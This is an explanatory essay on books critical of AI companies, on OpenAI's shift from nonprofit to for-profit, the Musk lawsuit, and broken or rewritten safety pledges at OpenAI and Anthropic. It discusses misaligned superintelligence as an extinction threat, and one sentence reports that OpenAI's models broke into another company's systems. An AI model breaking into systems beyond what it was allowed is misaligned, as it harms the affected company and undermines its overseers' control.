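# Books on the AI industry's conduct and on extinction risk: what companies promised, what they did, and what critics want done

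## The books and what they accuse AI companies of

Two bestselling books of 2025 attack the companies building artificial intelligence. *Empire of AI*, which the journalist Karen Hao published in May, is a history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hao argues that OpenAI and its rivals have taken from workers and poor communities while promising to benefit everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have spent their careers on the dangers of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. They argue that the companies are trying to build something that would kill everyone on Earth, whatever the companies intend.

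Industry critics such as Hao object to what AI companies do now to workers, creators, communities and the public, while extinction-risk authors such as Yudkowsky and Soares object to the goal the companies are working towards. The two groups have limited patience for each other, but both complaints stem from how companies make AI, so this section starts there.

### How companies train a model

The model inside a chatbot is a set of numbers, around a trillion in large models, together with a program that uses them to continue whatever text it receives. Engineers start with random numbers and run the model on training data, which is the text, images and other material the company has collected. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, at each point in the text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts every number very slightly in the direction that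 would have made the right answer more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including computer code, legal argument and the worst abuse on the internet.

A company can't sell that, so it trains the model a second time. People write sample answers, or read two answers and mark the better one, and the company uses this work to adjust the model's numbers again. Companies also train models on problems where a computer can check the result, such as writing a program that must pass a test. People also label examples of what the product should never produce. In 2021 OpenAI gave this work to an outsourcing firm called Sama, whose staff in Kenya read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse and sorted them by type, so that a filter could learn to catch such text. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Hao's book, reports that one of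 them, Mophat Okinyi, had to read 15,000 passages a month. OpenAI used its own models to generate some of the passages. A data worker is anyone a company pays to label, rate, write or filter material for AI systems.

Hao builds on the scaling laws that OpenAI's researchers popularised, which hold that a model improves predictably as its makers increase the amount of data, the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and the compute, meaning the chips and processing time. Each further step of improvement takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. *Asking important questions about AI*, a review in Position Papers, quotes Hao as writing that GPT-4 was by one measure reportedly over fifteen thousand times larger than GPT-1, which OpenAI had released five years earlier. Growth of that kind requires more text, electricity, cooling water and human labour.

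Yudkowsky and Soares instead build on the fact that engineers do not understand the AI systems they make, which the two describe as "grown, not crafted". Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland academic who also directs Effective Altruism Australia, explains the phrase in a review of both books, Pearls and Irritations' *If we don't control the AI industry, it could end up controlling us* (2025). He says that people who build a rocket know what each part does, while people who train a model reward the behaviour they like and hope that it learned the right lesson. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.

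Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition Bishop quotes in *AI will kill us/save us*. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. The line between the two is blurry, because an AGI that runs faster than a person and in a million copies is already superhuman in some respects. Hao thinks this blurriness is useful to the companies, because almost any present harm or expense looks acceptable when compared with a benefit that nobody has to specify.

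### Hao's reporting and the comparison with empires

Hao trained as a mechanical engineer at MIT, worked briefly at a start-up, and then covered AI for *MIT Technology Review* and the *Wall Street Journal*. She wrote the first major profile of OpenAI after visiting its office in 2019, and the company disliked it so much that it refused to speak to her for three years. OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees for the book, then withdrew the invitation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not talk to her and publicly criticised the book.

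She turned to other sources. The interviewer in *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) says the book draws on some 300 interviews with about 260 people, including around 90 current or former OpenAI staff and another 40 people from companies such as Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She also had internal memos and messages. Drawing on these sources, she reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, twice burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence at company retreats. She also reported from Kenya, Colombia, Chile and Uruguay, among data workers and people fighting data centres.

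Hao argues that OpenAI began by promising to benefit humanity, then chose to pursue AGI through sheer scale, setting off a race that enriches a few companies at the expense of people with little say in it. That choice is central to her argument, because she does not oppose AI as such. Hughey (2025), in *'Empire of AI' reflects on cutting edge of innovation*, quotes her closing argument that "significantly smaller AI models" could serve much of what society needs.

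Hao had arrived at the word "empire" earlier. In MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), the introduction to a series of reports from four countries, she compared AI companies with colonial powers. She wrote that the companies do not seize land as the conquistadors did or run on mass slavery, and that saying they repeat that violence would belittle it. But she thought they shared the colonisers' desire to expand and their assumption that poor people abroad can manage on less.

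By the time of the book the comparison had four parts, which Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, separates usefully:

- a civilising mission, in this case AGI for the good of all
- the taking of resources, meaning data as well as water and energy
- the exploitation of labour, both the data workers and the people whose jobs the product may replace
- control over knowledge, since the companies employ so many of the experts who might otherwise judge them

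Hao also now describes each AI company as its own empire, where she had first described the whole industry as one. She made the change because historical empires justified themselves by pointing at worse ones, as the British did when they claimed to be better than the Dutch. OpenAI's founders set it up as the virtuous alternative to Google, and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic as the safer alternative to OpenAI. This part of the comparison probably explains the most, because it accounts for why people who say they fear a technology keep starting new companies to build it.

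Other parts of Hao's argument are weaker. The one historical case she develops is the British East India Company, which began in trade and ended up governing much of India. But the Company had an army and collected taxes, and no AI company does either. In *Empires of AI*, a review on a personal site, Tufte (2026) tests the label against the historian Yuval Noah Harari's definition of empire and finds that it partly fits. AI companies have the unlimited appetite Harari describes, and they spread one culture through one product. But they don't claim to rule, since they work through markets and through dependence on their services. Tufte still leans towards keeping the word, because companies can hold power without formally claiming authority. He criticizes Hao more strongly for never asking whether AI might leave most people better off, as Harari thinks empires often did.

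Dessewffy's objection is about causes, and it is more damaging. The collapse of Venezuela's economy created the poverty that makes a Venezuelan engineer label images for pennies. AI companies used that poverty and perhaps deepened it, but they did not create it, and some people survived on the work. Hao concedes part of this when she describes data firms looking for countries in crisis. Whether such a firm exploits its workers or helps them depends on what it could have paid and what it told them about the job before they took it. Calling the firm an empire does not settle either point. Deck adds that the pattern is older than OpenAI, since Facebook and other platforms had already signed up users across poor countries without spending enough to protect them.

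None of this undermines the reporting, which is what most reviewers praised. Tim Wu, a law professor and former White House official, called the book a corrective to technology journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley. The National Book Critics Circle gave Hao its nonfiction award for 2025. Bishop worked for seventeen years at Appen, one of the data firms Hao describes, though in a different division. She writes that what she saw there from a distance supports Hao's account of platforms that treated workers as disposable.

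The complaints are mostly about balance. Deck, who admires the book, finds that the colonial argument often disappears while Hao returns to office intrigue at OpenAI. The Position Papers reviewer calls her "not fair-minded" and says one could write a similar chapter about the supply chain of electric cars. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* is a favourable review but calls the book's remedies "a little rudimentary". Hao also badly misstated the water use of a planned data centre in Chile, and has acknowledged the mistake.

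### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky helped to create the industry he now attacks. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he started out trying to build AGI himself and turned to warning about it once he saw how hard such a system would be to control. His warnings attracted people to the idea of AGI. According to The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025), he helped to introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder, and Altman has credited him with influencing the founding of OpenAI. By April 2022 he had more or less given up on a technical solution. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) opens with Yudkowsky's April Fool's Day post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death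 with dignity".

Their book argues from the nature of training, with parables and one invented story of how human extinction might happen. It has no leaked memos, and its argument does not depend on anyone at an AI company behaving badly. They argue that training cannot reliably give an AI the goals its makers want, so a superintelligence would end up wanting something else, would be far better than people at getting it, and would leave no human survivors. They add that humanity would get no second attempt, so governments should halt work toward superintelligence everywhere.

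Reviewers disagreed far more sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than about Hao's book. Its website carries endorsements from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the book "sober but highly readable". Such a site prints only praise, but neither man has an obvious stake in the subject. The *New Yorker* put the book on its list of the year's best. But Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, and Adam Becker wrote in the *Atlantic* that it failed to make a scientific case. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, found the situation worrying, though much less so than the book suggests.

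Some of the more telling criticism came from readers who already took the danger seriously. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with premises they do not fully explain. Collier was writing for a magazine close to the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The Transformer reviewer found the book a chore to read but thought it ought to be a wake-up call. Noetel grants that the authors look overconfident, but fairly points out that uncertainty about the future is no reason to expect it to turn out well.

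### The books around them

Kate Crawford was a forerunner of Hao, and her *Atlas of AI* (2021) traced the industry back to a lithium mine, Amazon's warehouses and collections of photographs that researchers had gathered without consent. The review in *Science* already used the headline "AI empires". *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, examines the labour in more detail. They developed the idea for the book during fieldwork among data workers in East Africa, and they also write about a European voice actor who now competes for work with a synthetic copy of her voice.

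Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team, published *The AI Con* in the same month as *Empire of AI*. They criticize the same targets as Hao, but also argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for ordinary automation, a claim her argument doesn't depend on. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They think people who predict that AI will bring abundance and people who predict that it will cause extinction are both wrong to believe in AI at all. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in June 2026. The "reverse centaur" of the title is a worker who has to serve a machine, as opposed to a "centaur", whom a machine assists.

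In *Obsolete* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely tries to join the two complaints by cutting through "false binaries", mainly the one between AI as an existing harm and AI as a threat to everyone's existence. The subtitle describes a trillion-dollar race "to replace us". Replacement is a reasonable place to look for common ground, since a machine that can do all of a person's work would create the labour problem that worries the industry's critics and would be a long step towards what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

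### Broken promises and dangerous goals

The two main books differ in how much their arguments depend on OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI had kept its word, remained a plain non-profit, published its research and paid Okinyi well, much of Hao's case would no longer apply. Yudkowsky and Soares's case would not change, because a generous and honest company that built a misaligned superintelligence would kill as many people as a greedy one. Noetel imagines them telling Hao that she is dividing her attention "between deck chairs and the iceberg".

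Hao could reply that the iceberg is a forecast, while the data workers are people she has met. But Dessewffy points out that she never seriously examines whether AGI can be built, and instead treats it as a story that companies tell. If AGI can be built, exposing the story does not remove the danger.

One accusation is that a company broke its promise. The other is that its goal was dangerous to begin with, so it could do great harm even if it kept the promise. The evidence for the first is a record of what the company said and then did. The second needs an argument about what the technology will do, and the company's good conduct doesn't answer it. Hao makes both accusations, since she also thinks that pursuing AGI through scale does harm even when the people pursuing it are sincere.

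## OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity and its turn to profit

OpenAI is the easiest company on which to test the charge of a broken promise, because it put its promises in writing and then kept revising them. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and whatever it earned had to serve its charitable purpose. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave about $38 million in the early years. Not For Private Gain, in *An Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which the organisation exists to benefit humanity and not for "the private gain of any person". (Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the later changes.)

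American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax filing. In its earliest filings, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that it wanted to share its plans openly. OpenAI dropped the sentence about sharing its plans in 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who compared the filings.

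### The charter and the cap

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before your own. OpenAI also pledged that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it feared a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions.

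But the full charter contained signs of the changes that followed. OpenAI wrote that it would need "substantial resources", that it had to stay at the cutting edge to have any influence, and that it expected to publish less of its research in future.

The money came through a new company, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit set up in March 2019 and controlled. Investors and employees could profit from it only up to a cap. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) set the cap at 100 times the investment for the first round of investors and expected lower multiples for later rounds. Any returns above the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

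The company added safeguards. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The investors' paperwork opened with a big purple box warning them that the mission came before their returns. OpenAI had about 100 employees and wrote that it was working on new technology and "not commercial products". It also left itself room to change these arrangements, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

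### The dismissal of Sam Altman

This design depended on a nonprofit board that could overrule anybody, including the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used that power to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

In Hao's account, the directors acted because they could no longer rely on what Altman told them. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had each told the outside directors that Altman said different things to different people, including about whether a new model needed a safety review. The directors also learned that Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he had not told them. The fund invested money from Microsoft and others in young AI firms.

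OpenAI has said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund and that the arrangement was temporary. He gave up control of the fund in 2024. Even if he could not have profited from it, the complaint has some merit, because the 2019 safeguards only work if directors know who owns what.

Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Sutskever changed sides and signed their letter. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their board seats. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board blamed the dismissal on a breakdown of trust. It concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

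People still disagree about why the staff revolted. A group of nonprofits and labour leaders later told California's attorney general that employees were protecting the value of their stakes. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers called this claim "outrageous" and wrote that the employees had dedicated themselves to the mission. The two motives are hard to separate, since at the time of the revolt OpenAI was arranging a sale that would let employees turn their stakes into cash. Either way, the nonprofit had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not keep him out. The capped-profit company had given its staff and investors a reason to resist, and it employed everyone the mission depended on.

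### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024. According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company whose investors could own shares without a cap on their returns.

Besides lifting the cap, OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

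The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft holds roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary stock, with no cap on their returns.

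Microsoft also keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. The founders had set up a charity so that no single company would own AGI. The concession to Microsoft has attracted less attention than the cap.

### What the nonprofit gave up

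Suppose an investor put $10 million into OpenAI in the first round and held the only outside claim on its profits. Under the cap, the investor could take up to 100 times the investment, or $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. With a 26% stake, the nonprofit instead gets 26% of all profits, from the first dollar.

| Total return | Investor, with the cap | Nonprofit, with the cap | Nonprofit, with a 26% stake |
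|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (50 times) | $500 million | nothing | $130 million |
| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | nothing | $260 million |
| $1.35 billion (135 times) | $1 billion | $350 million | $351 million |
| $5 billion (500 times) | $1 billion | $4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| $10 billion (1,000 times) | $1 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount at about 135 times the investment. Below that, the nonprofit does better with the stake. Far above it, the nonprofit loses most of what it would have received under the old arrangement. This calculation is simplified. Later investors had lower caps, which would lower the crossover point. The nonprofit also held a capped stake of its own in the old company, so it would have received something even at low returns.

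The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so a tenfold rise would value it at about $5 trillion, not counting any new shares. OpenAI has not said how much extra equity the foundation would receive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lost upside the warrant restores.

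Whether the restructuring was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. Taken literally, that means at least a hundred times more, which would have left the nonprofit with about 99% of the total. By that forecast the restructuring was a terrible trade for the nonprofit, and it was a good one only if OpenAI turns out to be a very large but otherwise ordinary company.

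The restructuring did give the nonprofit ready money, which it lacked under the old arrangement and might have lacked for decades. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, stressed that the foundation now has "major resources before AGI arrives" and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the restructuring a major loss for the public but counts the early money as a real benefit. It puts the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026, but adds that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, which could be as little as half of one percent of what it owned.

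### "Safely" and the tax filing

OpenAI's tax filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025, dropped the word "safely" from the company's mission. The two previous filings had described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new version was to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who spotted the change, saw this as a sign that OpenAI gave profits a higher priority than safety. He argued that without the word "safely" it would be hard to hold either of OpenAI's boards to account for safety.

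The missing "safely" in OpenAI's tax filing is weaker evidence than it first looks. Gioino writes that the word had appeared in every earlier filing, but the texts in the article show it only in those for 2022 and 2023. Earlier filings spoke of building "safe" AI. OpenAI had also used nearly the same words as the new sentence to state its mission in its 2018 charter, immediately followed by a commitment to build "safe and beneficial AGI". A tax form is also a poor source for the binding version of the mission, because the attorneys general tied the company to the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware announcement describes that mission as including "safe development and distribution".

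The other deletion deserves more attention than it got. For eight years OpenAI had told the tax authorities that it was not constrained by a need for financial return. That claim became hard to sustain once OpenAI had promised investors uncapped shares.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left the board in February 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI the next year. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning that he had given money for a stated purpose and OpenAI had to use it for that purpose. He also accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, reports that Musk wanted $134 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, a return to nonprofit structure, and Altman's removal from the board.

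In 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring before a trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called the emails Musk relied on "highly suggestive" but considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed, and that there was evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In January 2026 she said at a hearing that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk not to convert OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

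Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial in Oakland and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

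The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk blamed a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and said he would appeal. It is not clear whether he has done so.

In the case, Toner and McCauley testified under oath about the decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. Sutskever had already confirmed, in a deposition in October 2025, that he wrote a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also conceded that much of it came from Murati and that he had not checked it with others involved. This fits Hao's account but hardly confirms it independently, because both rely on the same few people. All three witnesses also came out of the affair badly, as Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and Sutskever left to start a rival company. Their evidence makes it very likely that the directors really did distrust Altman. Whether he deserved it is harder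 to judge, and the jury did not have to decide.

Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI as a charity, testified at the trial that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI makes three arguments in its defence, some stronger than others. It says that it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that its mission needs more capital than donations can supply, and that the foundation is still in charge.

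OpenAI is right about what it promised on legal structure, but its defense is weaker on the money. Neither the charter nor the 2019 announcement contains a pledge to keep the same structure, and the line about updating the implementation suggests that it could change. Taylor also maintains in his *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that OpenAI is still a nonprofit and "will continue to be one". That is true of the foundation, but the business that employs nearly everyone is a for-profit company. OpenAI also told the public plainly who would own the returns above the cap. It then gave most of those returns away, and a general warning that details might change is a weak defense of such a large change. Only those who took part in the founders' conversations can say what Altman told Musk in 2015.

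The argument that OpenAI needed more capital is stronger. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that GPT-3 had required more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, which came out two years earlier. Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and those who agreed to invest had made their money conditional on changing it. If OpenAI wanted to stay at the frontier, it probably did have to drop the profit cap or make a similar change.

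Hao replies that OpenAI chose the approach that costs this much. OpenAI's charter partly supports her, since it says the company would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build beneficial AGI, so OpenAI did not have to build it first. But the charter also says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, so both sides can cite it. OpenAI's current argument about its rivals fits less well with its earlier position. In 2018 it described a competitive race as the danger and promised to drop out of one if a responsible project got close. In 2025 its lawyers cited spending by Musk, Meta and Google as the reason to raise more money, warning that AGI might otherwise end up with companies that lack a charitable mission. Hao observes that empires argue in the same way, each pointing to a worse empire.

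The claim that the foundation keeps control is the easiest to check, because the states wrote down what control means. Gioino writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control", but that confuses ownership with votes. The foundation holds special shares, called Class N, which give it alone the power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware conditions add these requirements:

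- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and at least one more foundation director must give up any seat there within a year.
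- The company must publish a report on its mission every year.

On paper, this is much more than the critics of OpenAI in Hao's book might have expected in 2024, but it owes little to the company's goodwill. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta it was "just not true" that the company proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was true only because OpenAI had dropped its plan to do so ten days earlier, after the attorneys general objected.

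The weak point in the foundation's control is that mostly the same people oversee the company and run it. When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, although it must give California 21 days' notice before any change of control. In *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, a report by the news site CalMatters carried by San Jose Inside, experts said the nonprofit's control might be merely nominal.

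Some evidence suggests that the committee does its job. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. He called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that "ensures safety", roughly the reverse of what the attorneys general had negotiated.

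Not For Private Gain reviewed each condition in September 2026 and found OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with most of them. It doubted that OpenAI was following the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, mainly because OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems that July. It also found no sign that any staff were helping the committee with oversight. OpenAI had added two directors, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The second foundation-only director and the first yearly report, both due by late October 2026, were still missing. The group opposed the restructuring from the start and wants to find fault, but most of these points are on the public record, and OpenAI could answer several by publishing a contract.

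A stock market listing would put more strain on this arrangement, because OpenAI's directors must sometimes ignore shareholders and a listing would add thousands of them. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Altman then ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of unfinished work on safety and alignment (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026).

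That would fulfil the 2019 promise to put safety ahead of money. But a company might also say this when its losses are growing and Anthropic has overtaken it on revenue, as Dina reports of OpenAI. On 18 November, with Anthropic about to list, Altman repeated that OpenAI would go public at some point but gave no date, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation will keep its Class N powers after the listing, and that the safety committee will keep its right to stop a release.

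## Safety pledges and what became of them

Altman's statement that safety work should come before a listing is one of many voluntary assurances from AI companies. A company can break such a promise, rewrite it before it falls due, or word it so loosely that outsiders cannot tell whether it was kept. The differences matter, though critics often treat all three as betrayal. Outsiders can compare a rewritten policy with the old version, but a vague pledge gives them almost nothing to check.

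### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution and gave itself four years to find one. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. The team did publish one set of experiments, on using a weaker model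 to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, because the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. According to Tech Brew's summary, an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team got around 1% to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware.

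Whether OpenAI broke this promise depends on what it owed in the first year. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team receiving 1% or 2% was on schedule. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its compute then grew tenfold, the full 20% would amount to only 2% of the new total.

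OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. That summer, in reply to questions from US senators, it said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and said it was still honoring the commitment. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and promised the compute "to this effort". Company-wide safety work could also include almost any product testing before launch.

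So the pledge was too vague to check while the team existed. OpenAI broke it, at least as most people had understood it, by closing the team with three years left, because the team could no longer receive the rest of what was promised. Only OpenAI can know whether it has devoted as much to safety work of some kind. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more of OpenAI's safety researchers, including co-founder John Schulman, had left by late August 2024.

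### A skipped review and the exit papers

OpenAI also had a Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft, to review releases. In Hao's account, Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, an upgrade of GPT-4, for release without this board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea. The episode helped turn the directors against Altman in 2023.

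This evidence is weaker than the evidence about compute, because it depends on the recollections and messages of a few people who had fallen out with Altman, and because the rule was internal. But OpenAI had promised the White House that same summer to test its models before release, and whether a company keeps that kind of promise depends on its internal process.

Outsiders might have learned more about such episodes if former employees had been free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose the shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. Several of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for this reason.

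After the news site *Vox* revealed the terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never carried it out. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former staff from them.

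OpenAI broke no public promise here, but it paid the people who knew most about its conduct to keep quiet, even though it had pledged in its charter to put humanity first. The threat of losing shares was meant to stop people from speaking, so it may have worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more exact promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy was an early safety framework, a published document in which a company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

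The policy worked by if-then rules. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model crossed a set threshold, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), against misuse and theft of the model. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

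To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and switched them on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

But Anthropic also changed the rules over time. It admits to several shortfalls in the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it made what it called a minor revision, amending a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying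 to steal a model.

On 24 February 2026 it replaced the whole policy. Under version 3.0, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement:

- Anthropic keeps two lists of safeguards. It plans to carry out the first whatever its competitors do. The second sets out what it thinks the whole industry would have to do, and Anthropic does not promise to do all of that alone.
- It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress.
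- Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, with some redactions, on how dangerous its models are and how its safeguards compare with the industry-wide list.
- Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in certain circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models in February 2026 was capable enough to require this.

Anthropic's pledge no longer includes an automatic pause. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leaders judge both points themselves, and this condition does not require a delay if they think a competitor is ahead.

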